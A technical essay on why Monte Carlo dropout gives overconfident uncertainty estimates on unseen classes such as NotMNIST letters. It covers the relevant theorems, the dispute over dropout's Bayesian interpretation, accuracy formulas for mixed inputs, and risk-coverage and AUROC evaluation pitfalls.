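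The remaining premise is that $V$ has no zero entries in this last region, so every score depends on every feature. Each score then tends to plus or minus infinity, and the class probabilities converge to fixed values. If the scores also have different slopes in the growing feature, one score exceeds the others by an increasing margin, and the probability of its class approaches 1. For example, if the two highest scores rise by 0.5 and 0.3 per unit of distance, the slopes alone produce a margin of 2 after 10 units, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. After 50 units, the margin is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. Hein and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2019 for inputs in which every feature grows at once.

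Ulmer and Cinà expect the premise about $V$ to hold in most cases. It fails, for instance, where a boundary between two predicted classes runs parallel to the direction of travel. In one of their examples, which uses a classifier for two-dimensional synthetic data, the premise failed at about 6.3 percent of the plotted points, all in one region.

The result also applies to an average of several networks. Each dropout pass is a ReLU network with its own regions and $V$. If every pass meets the premises, the class probabilities from each pass converge, and so does their average. Confidence, predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities between passes then converge too. The user therefore cannot count on any of these scores to keep rising as inputs become stranger.

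However, a fixed uncertainty score need not be low. If half the passes become certain that the input is a 3 and half that it is a 7, the predictive entropy approaches 0.69 nats, all of it mutual information. Ulmer and Cinà do not establish how the final score depends on the differences between the networks.

The noise calculation suggests why MC-dropout passes agree. Far from the data, the margin is roughly the distance multiplied by the difference between two slopes. If switching off units changes that difference by only a few percent, its sign is the same in every pass, so every pass predicts the same class and the entropy tends to zero as the distance grows. This argument combines the two results, and neither paper proves it.

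The theorem does not strictly apply to images of letters, because greyscale pixel values are bounded and cannot be multiplied without limit. A blank pixel coded as zero also stays at zero whatever the factor. The pixels of a printed B fall within the same range as those of the digits. In addition, Ulmer and Cinà set out to model covariate shift and did not study new classes.

The mechanism can still operate within those bounds, because a margin of 5 is enough for softmax to give a probability of 0.993. If a letter has ink on 100 pixels where the typical digit has none, and each pixel adds only 0.05 to the margin between two digits, together they add 5. The theorem doesn't establish how often real letters have such margins.

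### Gaps in the training data

A new input can also fall in a gap between groups of training examples. Uncertainty should rise there, because the data do not determine the output. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that in a regression network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, MC-dropout's uncertainty cannot be higher in the gap than on both sides of it.

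The proof is short. Suppose that dropout acts on the hidden units and leaves the inputs alone. Hidden unit $i$ then has a fixed activation $\psi(a_i(x))$, where $a_i$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant and $\psi$ is the ReLU. The only random part is the switch on each output weight $w_i$, and the switches are independent. The variance of the output is therefore

$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\, \psi(a_i(x))^2$$

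Each squared activation is zero on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so it is a convex function of $x$, and so is any sum of squared activations. On a straight line between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the endpoints. So if the dropout passes agree closely on two groups of training examples, they must agree about as closely on every input between them.

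Changing the dropout rate does not help, because it only rescales the terms of the sum. A better optimiser or a different prior would not help either. Dependence between the weights could help, because it would add terms that can be negative. Dropout as Gal and Ghahramani interpret it largely excludes such dependence. *Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes* (2018) explains that such approximations treat the rows or individual entries of a weight matrix as independent.

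Foong and colleagues also checked that the problem lies in the approximation. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points and compared MC-dropout with two references for the exact Bayesian answer: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method of sampling weights, and a Gaussian process, which defines a distribution over functions directly and matches a Bayesian network of unlimited width. Both references were much less certain between the clusters than near them, while MC-dropout was equally confident in both places.

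The theorem does not cover the digit classifier, which had three hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers, some setting of the weights gives MC-dropout almost any pattern of means and variances. But training has to find that setting, and similar failures persisted in their experiments with deeper networks.

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compares MC-dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights were sampled. The MC-dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The task was to learn a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, none of them between −0.5 and 0.5.

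The 95 percent intervals of both Bayesian models widened in the gap and beyond the outermost points, while MC-dropout's interval stayed nearly constant. More training points improved MC-dropout's average prediction but did not make its interval widen in those regions, and noisier data widened the interval by about the same amount everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, MC-dropout made large errors inside the hole, although its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

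When Djupskås and colleagues repeated the training from different random seeds, each network again had a nearly constant spread, but the average curves differed, mostly where data were scarce. Combining predictions from several seeds therefore restored much of the widening. When they trained without dropout, the shape came even closer to that of the Bayesian models. A single network lacked the variation between separate solutions, which a deep ensemble also supplies.

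The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the Bayesian network used tanh units and the MC-dropout network used ReLU units. The one-dimensional tests also used only one dropout rate. Djupskås and colleagues call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely. Still, Foong and colleagues found the same lack of widening with other networks and data, so the choice of units is unlikely to explain it.

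### From regression to classification

These experiments show that the spread of dropout passes does not always increase where training data is missing, but we cannot infer from them how many letters a digit classifier will label with near certainty. A letter does not lie on a line between two digits in any simple sense, and Foong and colleagues consider the problem most serious for low-dimensional data, where test points often fall between training points.

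Classification also has a source of uncertainty that these regression tests lack, since each pass can split its probability between classes. MC-dropout can therefore flag a letter even when all the passes agree, but only if the letter falls near a boundary between predicted classes, such as 3 and 8.

A wider spread across dropout passes would warn the user of a regression model, but it can be invisible in a classifier's probabilities. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, the spread of a ReLU network's passes widened with distance from the data. The variance formula suggests that this happens because activations grow far from the data, and the noise grows with them. In a classifier, the margin tends to grow too. For example, a margin of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.12 may become a margin of 50 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Every pass is then more certain than before,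 even though the spread is ten times wider.

The variance formula carries over exactly to a classifier of any depth if dropout acts only on its last hidden layer. Let $h_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in that layer and $u_i$ the difference between its weights for two classes. The variance of the margin between those classes is

$$\text{Var}[\text{margin}] = p(1-p) \sum_i u_i^2 h_i^2$$

The image affects the prediction only through the activations $h_i$. If a letter produces the same activations as a handwritten 3, the dropout passes produce the same distribution of predictions for both images, so the MC-dropout uncertainty is also the same. This may not hold if earlier layers also use dropout, because the two images may have different activations in those layers.

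### The dispute over the Bayesian interpretation

A posterior distribution should narrow as evidence accumulates and stay wide where evidence is missing. Gal and Ghahramani disagree with their critics mainly about whether the spread of predictions across dropout passes behaves this way.

Osband's 2016 paper raised the first half of the objection, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) put it in the form of a lemma. Copying every training example a thousand times does not change the average training loss, so the same weights remain optimal. Since the dropout rate is also fixed, the distribution of the passes stays the same. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become much more certain.

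Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It also holds the penalty on large weights fixed relative to the average loss, whereas in the Bayesian derivation that relative penalty shrinks as data accumulate. A shrinking penalty could change the trained weights, but it would not make the dropout rate depend on the data. In Verdoja and Kyrki's model, that rate and the layer's width determine the relative spread.

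Le Folgoc and colleagues object to the form of the distribution that dropout produces. Each dropout pass either keeps a weight at its trained value or sets it to zero, so the passes can represent only a finite set of functions. In a regression example with ten weights, there were $2^{10}$, or 1,024, such functions. None of them was the true function, so dropout gave it zero probability. The exact posterior has a single smooth peak, whereas dropout produces many separate spikes at positions unrelated to the uncertainty in the data.

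A deep ensemble of ten networks is also a finite set and almost certainly leaves out the true function, yet it was more uncertain than MC-dropout about letters, so the zero probability matters less than it may seem. Le Folgoc and colleagues make a more relevant criticism. They argue that MC-dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that some weights are zero, then finds a single best value for each weight and draws the switches from the prior without fitting them to the data. If they are right, the disagreement between passes comes mostly from the dropout rate, which the user chooses.

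The second half of the objection, about missing evidence, follows from Gal's own formulas. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, he compares dropout with exact Bayesian linear regression. If an input feature is zero in every training example, the data contain no information about its weight, so the exact posterior for that weight is the prior, with a variance of 1. In Gal's solution for dropout, the trained value of the same weight is zero. Switching off a weight that is already zero changes nothing, so the passes agree completely about this feature despite the lack of evidence, whatever the dropout rate.

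Digit images have features of this kind because some pixels near the edge are blank in virtually every training image. If blank pixels enter the network as zeros, the digits provide no signal for adjusting the first-layer weights attached to them. Those weights affect the output when a large letter puts ink there. With dropout only in the hidden layers, every pass uses the same values for these weights, while networks trained from different starting weights can have different values. This could explain part of the ensemble's greater disagreement on letters, though nobody appears to have isolated the effect in that experiment.

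Because of this dispute, Yang and Yee (2023) excluded MC-dropout from their main study of missile aerodynamics in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*. Deciding what to call MC-dropout would not change its predictions on letters. Even an exact posterior could be confident about some letters, since it depends on the chosen network and prior.

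### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

Defenders of MC-dropout reply that the dropout rate should be tuned rather than set arbitrarily. In *Deep Insights*, Gal recommends choosing the rate at which the model gives held-out data the highest probability. He reports that lower rates reduce predictive uncertainty in a network of fixed size, and that the best rate is closer to 0.5 for larger networks. Both observations agree with the formula for the single linear layer.

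He also answers the objection about repeated data. If one optimises the dropout rate along with the weights, as part of the approximation, the best rate in linear regression falls to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. The passes then become identical, so the distribution narrows to a point, as a posterior normally would.

In deeper networks this worked unevenly. Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at various dropout rates and compared the Bayesian training objective with the probability that the networks gave to test data. For two assumed levels of noise in the data, rates that scored better on the objective also gave the test data higher probability. For a third level, the objective favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although the network without dropout did better on the test data. Gal suggested, as one possible explanation, that the dropout rate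 may be part of the model rather than the approximation. Le Folgoc and colleagues later argued something similar.

Searching for a good dropout rate means retraining the network for every candidate. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) takes less computation. It replaces the on-or-off switches with values that can vary continuously between on and off, so training can adjust the rate in small steps along with the weights. The rate can then change as more data arrive. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that it doesn't guarantee how quickly the error shrinks or how close the result is to exact inference.

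A tuned or learned dropout rate has a more basic limitation for unseen classes. Raising the rate makes the passes differ more on letters, but also on digits, where the extra noise can lower accuracy and make correct predictions needlessly uncertain. A training set of digits contains no letters, so the user cannot use it to find the best compromise. The model then uses the rate learned from digits for every letter.

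Collecting more digits could make the model more overconfident on letters. If the learned dropout rate falls as the training set grows, as it does in Gal's linear analysis, the passes will agree more closely on every image, including letters, even though the extra digits provide no information about them.

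## How accuracy depends on confidence when known and unknown inputs are mixed

When MC-dropout labels a letter "3" with near certainty, the error does harm only if the system acts on the prediction. How much such errors lower the system's accuracy depends on how many of these letters and how many correctly read digits it receives. To measure this effect, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their digit networks on a mix of MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters.

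The accuracy at a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 is the fraction of correct predictions among those with confidence of at least $\tau$. A letter that passes the threshold counts as an error whichever digit the network chose. Computing this for many thresholds gives a curve of accuracy against $\tau$. The procedure imitates a system that answers when it is confident and otherwise turns to a person or a simpler model.

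MC-dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble's was much higher.

Calibration provides a standard for judging such a curve. If confidence were calibrated on the mixed test set, the accuracy of the accepted predictions would equal their average confidence. Each accepted prediction has a confidence of at least $\tau$, so accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 would be at least 90 percent. The curve would also never fall as the threshold rose, because dropping the lowest confidences can only raise the average of the rest. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues say that the curve should rise steadily. If a network is calibrated only on digits, its curve may not have these properties when the test set also includes letters.

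### How many letters were in the mix?

At a threshold of zero, the system accepts everything, so the curve starts at the accuracy on digits multiplied by the share of digits in the test set. MNIST has 10,000 test digits. The letters were probably the part of NotMNIST that Bulatov cleaned by hand, but they may have come from the Hugging Face version, which has 10,000 test letters. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "notMNIST"* lists the number of samples as "187,24", apparently a misprint for 18,724. Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *TRADI* with 10,000 digits and 19,000 letters.

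With 98 percent accuracy on digits, the curve would start at about 34 percent if the test included 18,724 letters and at 49 percent if it included 10,000. In both cases the test contains far more unfamiliar inputs than most systems would meet in use, so the accuracies on the plot do not apply to other settings.

### Accuracy as a formula

Four quantities determine the accuracy at a given threshold:

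- $q$, the share of all inputs that come from unseen classes
- $a$, the share of inputs from known classes that the system accepts
- $r$, the accuracy on those accepted inputs from known classes
- $u$, the share of inputs from unseen classes that the system accepts

The system accepts a fraction $(1-q)a$ of all inputs from known classes and $qu$ from unseen classes. Only the first group can contain correct answers, and a fraction $r$ of it does. Therefore

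$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{(1-q)\,a\,r}{(1-q)\,a + q\,u}$$

Suppose 10,000 images arrive, of which 2,000 are letters, so $q = 0.2$. The system accepts 95 percent of the digits, or 7,600, and labels 99 percent of those correctly, or 7,524. If it also accepts 30 percent of the letters, it makes 600 more errors. Its accuracy on accepted images is then 7,524 out of 8,200, or 91.8 percent. Only 76 of the 676 errors are misread digits, so a better digit classifier would hardly help.

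The table varies the mix, with $a = 0.95$ and $r = 0.99$ fixed. Its last row uses 10,000 digits and 18,724 letters, which is probably the mix in the original test.

| Share of letters, $q$ | Accuracy if $u = 0.30$ | Accuracy if $u = 0.05$ | Largest $u$ that allows 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 91.8% | 97.7% | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 75.2% | 94.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.65 | 62.2% | 90.1% | 0.02 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for $u$. For a target accuracy $A$,

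$$u \le \frac{1-q}{q}\, a \left(\frac{r}{A} - 1\right)$$

If $r$ is below $A$, no value of $u$ is small enough, because the system would miss the target even if every input were a digit. Here $r$ exceeds the target by only four percentage points, so when half the inputs are letters, the system can accept at most one letter in 25.

The curve is related through $u$ to the peak near zero in MC-dropout's entropy histogram. A letter with an entropy of at most 0.05 has a confidence of at least 0.95, so at every threshold up to 0.95, $u$ is at least the share of letters with such low entropy.

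### When a higher threshold helps

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $(1-q)a$ gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r}{1 + \dfrac{q}{1-q}\cdot\dfrac{u}{a}}$$

For a fixed mix, accuracy depends on $r$ and the ratio $u/a$. If $r$ hardly changes, raising the threshold improves accuracy when it removes a larger fraction of the accepted letters than of the accepted digits. More generally, raising the threshold improves accuracy when the predictions it removes are less accurate than the accepted predictions as a whole.

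The next table compares two hypothetical classifiers on equal numbers of digits and letters. They behave identically on digits. The first accepts steadily fewer letters as the confidence threshold rises, while the second assigns a confidence very close to 1 to about 8 percent of the letters.

| Threshold | Digits accepted, $a$ | Accuracy on those, $r$ | Letters accepted, first classifier | Accuracy, first classifier | Letters accepted, second classifier | Accuracy, second classifier |
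|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 49.0% | 100% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 98.5% | 60% | 61.3% | 50% | 65.4% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99.0% | 10% | 89.6% | 12% | 87.9% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 99.8% | 1% | 98.6% | 10% | 88.7% |
| 0.999 | 60% | 100% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 9% | 87.0% |
| 0.9999 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 8% | 83.3% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the second classifier does better. Raising its threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 still improves accuracy a little, because 83.6 percent of the predictions this removes are correct, compared with 87.9 percent of all predictions kept at 0.9. Raising it further to 0.999 lowers accuracy, because that step removes a fifth of all digits but only 1 percent of letters, so 94.5 percent of the removed predictions are correct.

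A group of letters at the very top of the confidence scale therefore limits what any threshold can achieve. Suppose a fraction $c$ of inputs from unseen classes has a confidence that rounds to 1. Every usable threshold accepts all of them, so $u$ is at least $c$. Even if the system accepts every digit and reads each one correctly,

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1-q}{(1-q) + q\,c}$$

With $c = 0.05$, the limit is 98.8 percent when a fifth of the inputs are letters, 95.2 percent when half are, and 69 percent when nine tenths are. Reaching it requires a threshold that rejects no digits, which is not possible with real networks.

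The limit matters most when errors are expensive. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as asking a person, answering is worthwhile only when more than 90 percent of the accepted predictions are correct. The first classifier easily meets that condition at a threshold of 0.99. The second does not meet it at any threshold in the table, so sending every image to a person would be cheaper.

### Ties at the top of the scale

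Some of the crowding near 1 can come from rounding. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, and anything much closer to 1 rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the scores differ by about 17. All predictions beyond that point have a confidence of exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that rounding errors in softmax outputs are common. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected about 82 percent of outputs in 32-bit arithmetic and about 2 percent in 64-bit. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic alone raised the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary test images from 0.86 to 0.95. With a small convolutional network on house numbers, rounding affected 17 percent of cases. They recommend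 storing the scores as 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a constant before softmax.

Either measure takes little effort and is worth trying before concluding that a threshold cannot work. But more decimal places only reveal the order of predictions that were tied. If the network's scores favour one digit as strongly for a letter as for a well-written digit, a threshold still cannot separate the two images.

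### A threshold chosen on known classes

People usually choose a threshold by trying several on held-out data. Jaeger and colleagues say a user might want to withhold at most a certain share of predictions, such as 20 percent, or to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below a limit, such as 5 percent. They point out that neither aim requires calibrated confidence, as long as correct predictions tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

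If the held-out data contain only digits, however, they give values only for $a$ and $r$. Suppose a threshold of 0.9 accepts 95 percent of these digits with 99 percent accuracy. If a fifth of the inputs in use are letters, the accuracy on accepted inputs could be anywhere from 78.4 percent, if the system accepts every letter, to 99 percent, if it rejects every letter. Collecting more digits would not narrow this range, because digits don't show how many letters the system accepts.

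Formal guarantees have the same weakness. Jaeger and colleagues tested an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks the confidence threshold with the highest coverage while keeping the probability of exceeding a chosen error rate below a set limit. They aimed for an error rate of at most 15 percent on CIFAR-100, using confidence scores from ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate whether the classifier is right. The guarantee held on new images from the same distribution but began to fail on corrupted images.

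The classifier still labels some corrupted images correctly, but every input it accepts from an unseen class is an error. There is therefore even less reason to expect the guarantee to hold when unseen classes are present.

Adding letters to the held-out data helps, since the user can then measure $u$. Choosing a threshold from this data still assumes that the letters resemble the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive in use, and that those inputs will arrive in the same proportion. A threshold that rejects most printed letters may accept many handwritten ones, or many punctuation marks. The proportion matters even if the kind of input stays the same. Suppose the user picks a threshold that gives 95 percent accuracy when a fifth of the inputs are letters, which in the earlier example means accepting 16 percent of the letters. If the share of letters later rises to half, accuracy falls to 84.7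 percent with the same network, threshold and kind of letter.

### Estimating the share of unseen classes in use

The proportion $q$ is thus a property of the place where the system operates. The user has to estimate it there, and the most obvious signal, a change in how often the system answers, is not enough. The share of all inputs that the system accepts is

$$\text{coverage} = (1-q)\,a + q\,u$$

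Suppose the system accepted 95 percent of held-out digits but accepts only 82 percent of inputs in use. The fall suggests that something unfamiliar is arriving. Several explanations fit the same figure, even if the digits themselves have not changed:

| Share of unseen classes, $q$ | Share of those accepted, $u$ | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 82% | 99.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 82% | 91.8% |
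| 0.50 | 0.69 | 82% | 57.3% |

In the top row, the system rejects every unfamiliar input, so coverage drops, as the user would want. In the bottom row, more than 40% of the answers are wrong. In the most dangerous case, the system would accept letters as readily as digits, and coverage would not fall at all.

To distinguish these cases, someone has to check which inputs in a random sample belong to a known class. If 80 of 400 inputs do not, the estimate of $q$ is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.02 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.16 to 0.24. With $u = 0.30$ and the usual values for digits, accuracy would then lie between 90.0 and 93.4 percent. The estimate of $u$ is less precise because it uses only the 80 unknown inputs. At $u = 0.30$, its standard error is about 0.05.

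If the user only wants to know how accurate the system is now, it is more direct to check a random sample of accepted predictions. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, since a rate of 1 percent would produce at least one error in about 95 of 100 such samples. The sample needs to include the most confident predictions, because a firm that reviews only uncertain cases will miss the letters that MC-dropout classifies with high confidence.

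Separate estimates of $q$ and $u$ are useful when the mix of known and unknown inputs changes, because the user can put the new mix into the formula without running a new test. The user can also use them to judge whether the problem deserves much effort. If only 1 percent of inputs come from unseen classes, accepting 30 percent of those inputs lowers accuracy from 99.0 to 98.7 percent.

### Comparing methods at the same coverage

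A plot of accuracy against the confidence threshold can compare MC-dropout with an ensemble, but it does not show how many predictions each method still makes. A method could look better at a threshold of 0.9 merely because it is less confident about everything and accepts fewer inputs.

Rescaling the confidence scores can change the accuracy curve without improving the classifier. Suppose a user squares every confidence score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81. The predictions stay in the same order, but a threshold of 0.9 on the squared scores corresponds to about 0.95 on the original ones. The accuracy curve therefore shifts, and it usually looks better.

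Researchers avoid this problem by plotting risk against coverage. Jaeger and colleagues define risk as the error rate among accepted predictions, or one minus their accuracy, and coverage as the share of inputs accepted. Squaring the confidences doesn't change the curve, because the curve depends only on the order in which predictions are rejected.

MC-dropout's low accuracy at high thresholds could be such an effect of scale. If its confidence were 0.9999 for digits and 0.99 for letters, a much stricter threshold would separate them. Franchi and colleagues' repeat of the experiment helps to check this because they also reported measures that depend only on how the inputs rank by confidence. Their network had the same hidden layers as the original, and their ensemble had 20 members.

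| Method | AUROC between letters and digits | Digits rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of letters |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.940 | 24.6% |
| MC-dropout | 0.918 | 35.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.972 | 9.2% |

MC-dropout ranked the images worse than the ensemble did, so scale does not explain the whole gap. It also ranked them worse than a single ordinary network without averaging. If 99 percent of accepted digits are correct, the figures in the last column imply that, with 19,000 letters in the mix, MC-dropout is 86 percent accurate and the ensemble 90 percent. The ensemble also answers on 35 percent of all images, compared with 25 percent for MC-dropout.

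That calculation treats letters as the class to detect, which fits Franchi and colleagues' description of their scores. If they instead set the threshold to accept 95 percent of digits, the same percentages would be the shares of letters accepted, and the implied accuracy would be 58 percent for MC-dropout and 84 percent for the ensemble. The ensemble has the higher implied accuracy on both readings, but the gap differs greatly between them.

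Ranking the methods by expected calibration error (ECE) gives yet another order. Over the digits and letters together, Franchi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.305 for the single network, 0.462 for the ensemble and 0.494 for MC-dropout. A low ECE on a mixed test set therefore does not prove that a method separates known from unknown inputs well.

The ensemble's curve can be improved too. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) describes an ensemble in which each network has a fixed random function added to its output, so that for very wide networks the ensemble approximates the posterior of a Gaussian process. On digits and letters together, ensembles of ten such networks had more than 15 percent lower error than ordinary deep ensembles at a threshold of 0.6, but they made about 0.2 percent more errors on digits alone. In terms of the formula, $r$ was slightly lower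 and $u$ was much lower. For one computationally demanding comparison, the experiment used only half of each test set, keeping the ratio of digits to letters the same so that the error curves stayed comparable.

The gain did not appear on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with house numbers, where the curves showed no clear difference. It also depended on a setting for the size of the training targets. When every method used the same value, the modified ensembles again did better on the unfamiliar images and slightly worse on the familiar ones. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* describes a general trade-off between more confident predictions, which tend to do better on familiar data, and more cautious ones, which tend to do better on unfamiliar data. An accuracy curve without coverage shows the benefit of caution but not how many predictions fall below the confidence threshold.

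### The area under the risk-coverage curve

To compare methods with a single number, one can average the risk over all levels of coverage. This is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC):

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 \text{risk}(C)\, dC$$

where $C$ is the coverage. Lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it as the main measure for detecting a classifier's errors, since it reflects both how many errors the classifier makes and how well its confidence ranks them. Dropout can change which inputs the network gets wrong, so a score that measures only the ranking could reward a method for adding errors that are easy to detect.

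On a mixed test set, even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero. Let $s$ be the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A perfect ranking accepts these first, with no risk. After that every further prediction is an error, and at coverage $C$ the risk is $1 - s/C$. Integrating from $s$ to 1 gives

$$\text{AURC}_{\min} = 1 - s + s \ln s$$

If a model classifies 98 percent of digits correctly, the lowest possible AURC is 0.025 when a fifth of the inputs are letters and 0.16 when half are. An AURC of 0.16 could therefore be the best possible result on one test set and a poor result on another, so AURC values are comparable only when they come from the same mix.

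Higher coverage is also not always better here. In the earlier example with $q = 0.2$, the system that accepted 30 percent of letters had a coverage of 82 percent, and the system that accepted 5 percent had a coverage of 77 percent. The second system's coverage is lower because it correctly rejects more letters. AURC still includes the range of coverage where only wrong predictions are left to accept. A user who plans to answer on at most half the inputs should look at the part of the curve up to 50 percent coverage.

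When many predictions have a confidence of exactly 1, the result depends on how the program handles ties. Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier program accepted tied predictions one at a time in an arbitrary order, which added noise to the result. Their version accepts all tied predictions together, as a real threshold would.

They also propose leaving misclassified inputs from known classes out of the calculation when the aim is to study unseen classes. The remaining errors then all come from unseen classes, which makes it easier to see how a method handles them. Someone deciding whether to use the system should include the misread digits, because they are also wrong answers.

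### When AUROC misleads

Many studies of unseen classes instead report the AUROC between known and unknown inputs. Here, this is the probability that a randomly chosen digit has higher confidence than a randomly chosen letter. A value of 1 means that every digit has higher confidence than every letter, while random ranking would give 0.5.

AUROC does not depend on $q$ because it compares one digit with one letter at a time. This makes results from different test sets easier to compare, but users cannot predict the system's accuracy from an AUROC of 0.95 alone. Jaeger and colleagues also object that AUROC between known and unseen inputs rewards a method for keeping every digit, including those the classifier gets wrong. They prefer to test whether confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, whatever the cause of the error.

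AUROC can obscure near-certain mistakes, mainly because it averages over all digit-letter pairs. Suppose 5 percent of letters receive higher confidence than every digit and the other 95 percent receive lower confidence than every digit. A randomly chosen digit outranks a randomly chosen letter 95 percent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95, which most readers would consider strong. Yet a threshold strict enough to exclude all the digits accepts only letters, so accuracy on the accepted inputs is zero.

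Suppose a second method has the opposite fault. It ranks 95 percent of digits above every letter and the remaining 5 percent below every letter, so its AUROC is also 0.95. The comparison below assumes that half the inputs are letters and that the classifier reads every digit correctly.

| | 5% of letters rank above every digit | 5% of digits rank below every letter |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC between digits and letters | 0.95 | 0.95 |
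| Accuracy on the most confident 2.5% of inputs | 0% | 100% |
| Highest accuracy at any threshold | 95.2% | 100% |
| Coverage at that accuracy | 52.5% | up to 47.5% |
| AURC (0.153 for a perfect ranking) | 0.254 | 0.171 |

The second method unnecessarily sends a few readable digits to a person, but the first makes its worst mistakes on the predictions its user has the least reason to check. AURC distinguishes the two methods because errors at the top of the confidence ranking raise the risk at every later level of coverage.

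Real rankings are less extreme, and Franchi and colleagues' AUROC of 0.918 for MC-dropout could result from some letters ranking very high, some digits ranking very low, or both. Measuring the share of letters accepted at the user's intended threshold is a more direct way to distinguish these cases. The accuracy formula also requires this share, along with an estimate of $q$.

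## What later benchmarks found

The 2016 experiment on letters used one small network and a dropout rate chosen by hand. Later studies tuned the rate, used other networks, and tested on photographs, news articles and DNA. They mostly confirm that MC-dropout is overconfident on unseen classes. But ordinary networks are also overconfident on these classes, as are ensembles to a lesser degree, so dropout causes only part of the problem.

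### Letters again, with a tuned dropout rate

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reported a much larger comparison. Lakshminarayanan was a co-author, so the comparison isn't an independent check on his earlier paper, but it tested MC-dropout under better conditions. An automatic search chose the dropout rate, learning rate and batch size that gave the highest probability to the correct labels of held-out digits. MC-dropout averaged 300 passes, and the ensemble had ten networks. The digit classifier was LeNet, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units showed similar trends.

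The comparison covered seven methods: an ordinary network, the same network with its confidence corrected on held-out digits, MC-dropout, a deep ensemble, stochastic variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that act only on the last layer. Most of the methods made predictions with very low entropy and high confidence on NotMNIST letters. Ovadia and colleagues describe these methods as "confidently wrong about completely OOD data".

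So a badly chosen dropout rate can't be the whole explanation, although the search had no letters to learn from.

Stochastic variational inference did better on letters, where it was the least confident method, but it was also the least accurate on ordinary digits. It learns a mean and a spread for each weight and draws new weights for every pass, so the training data influence how much each weight varies. Ovadia and colleagues found the method hard to use with larger datasets and other architectures, and they warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not carry over to their other tests.

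### Average confidence on letters

Chandorkar and Kharbanda (2024), in *Divergent Ensemble Networks*, repeated the letter test on a smaller scale and published averages. Their method trains networks that share their first layers and have separate later layers. They also tested bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different random resample of the data.

| Method | Mean confidence on letters | Mean entropy | Mean variance |
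|---|---|---|---|
| MC-dropout | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.005 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.041 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.042 |
| Shared first layers, separate branches | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.038 |

MC-dropout is again the most confident method, but the ensemble is nearly as overconfident. The lowest possible confidence is 0.1, which MC-dropout exceeds by 0.65 and the ensemble by 0.58.

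The variance, which seems to measure how much the members' outputs differ, is nearly eight times as large for the ensemble as for MC-dropout. The branched networks have most of the ensemble's variance even though they share their first layers. This fits the earlier argument that dropout passes give similar outputs because they use the same trained weights.

I would not lean on the exact numbers.

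The paper gives no error bars. It also lists an accuracy of about 10 percent on letters, although a digit classifier cannot label a letter correctly. The program probably compared the ten letter codes with the ten digit codes, which match by chance a tenth of the time. Chandorkar and Kharbanda also write that MC-dropout gives high confidence to some letters, but an average cannot show whether a group of near-certain predictions exists. Their table supports the ranking of the methods better than the peak near zero.

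### Two ways to average entropy

Comparisons of this kind depend on which entropy a study reports, because only predictive entropy, not mean entropy, includes the disagreement between members.

Suppose every dropout pass gives an image of a letter a 0.9 probability of being a "3" and a 0.1 probability of being a "7", while in an ensemble half the networks do the same and the other half reverse the two probabilities. Each single output has an entropy of 0.33, so the two methods appear equally uncertain when measured by mean entropy. But the ensemble's averaged prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, while MC-dropout's is still 0.9 for "3" with an entropy of 0.33.

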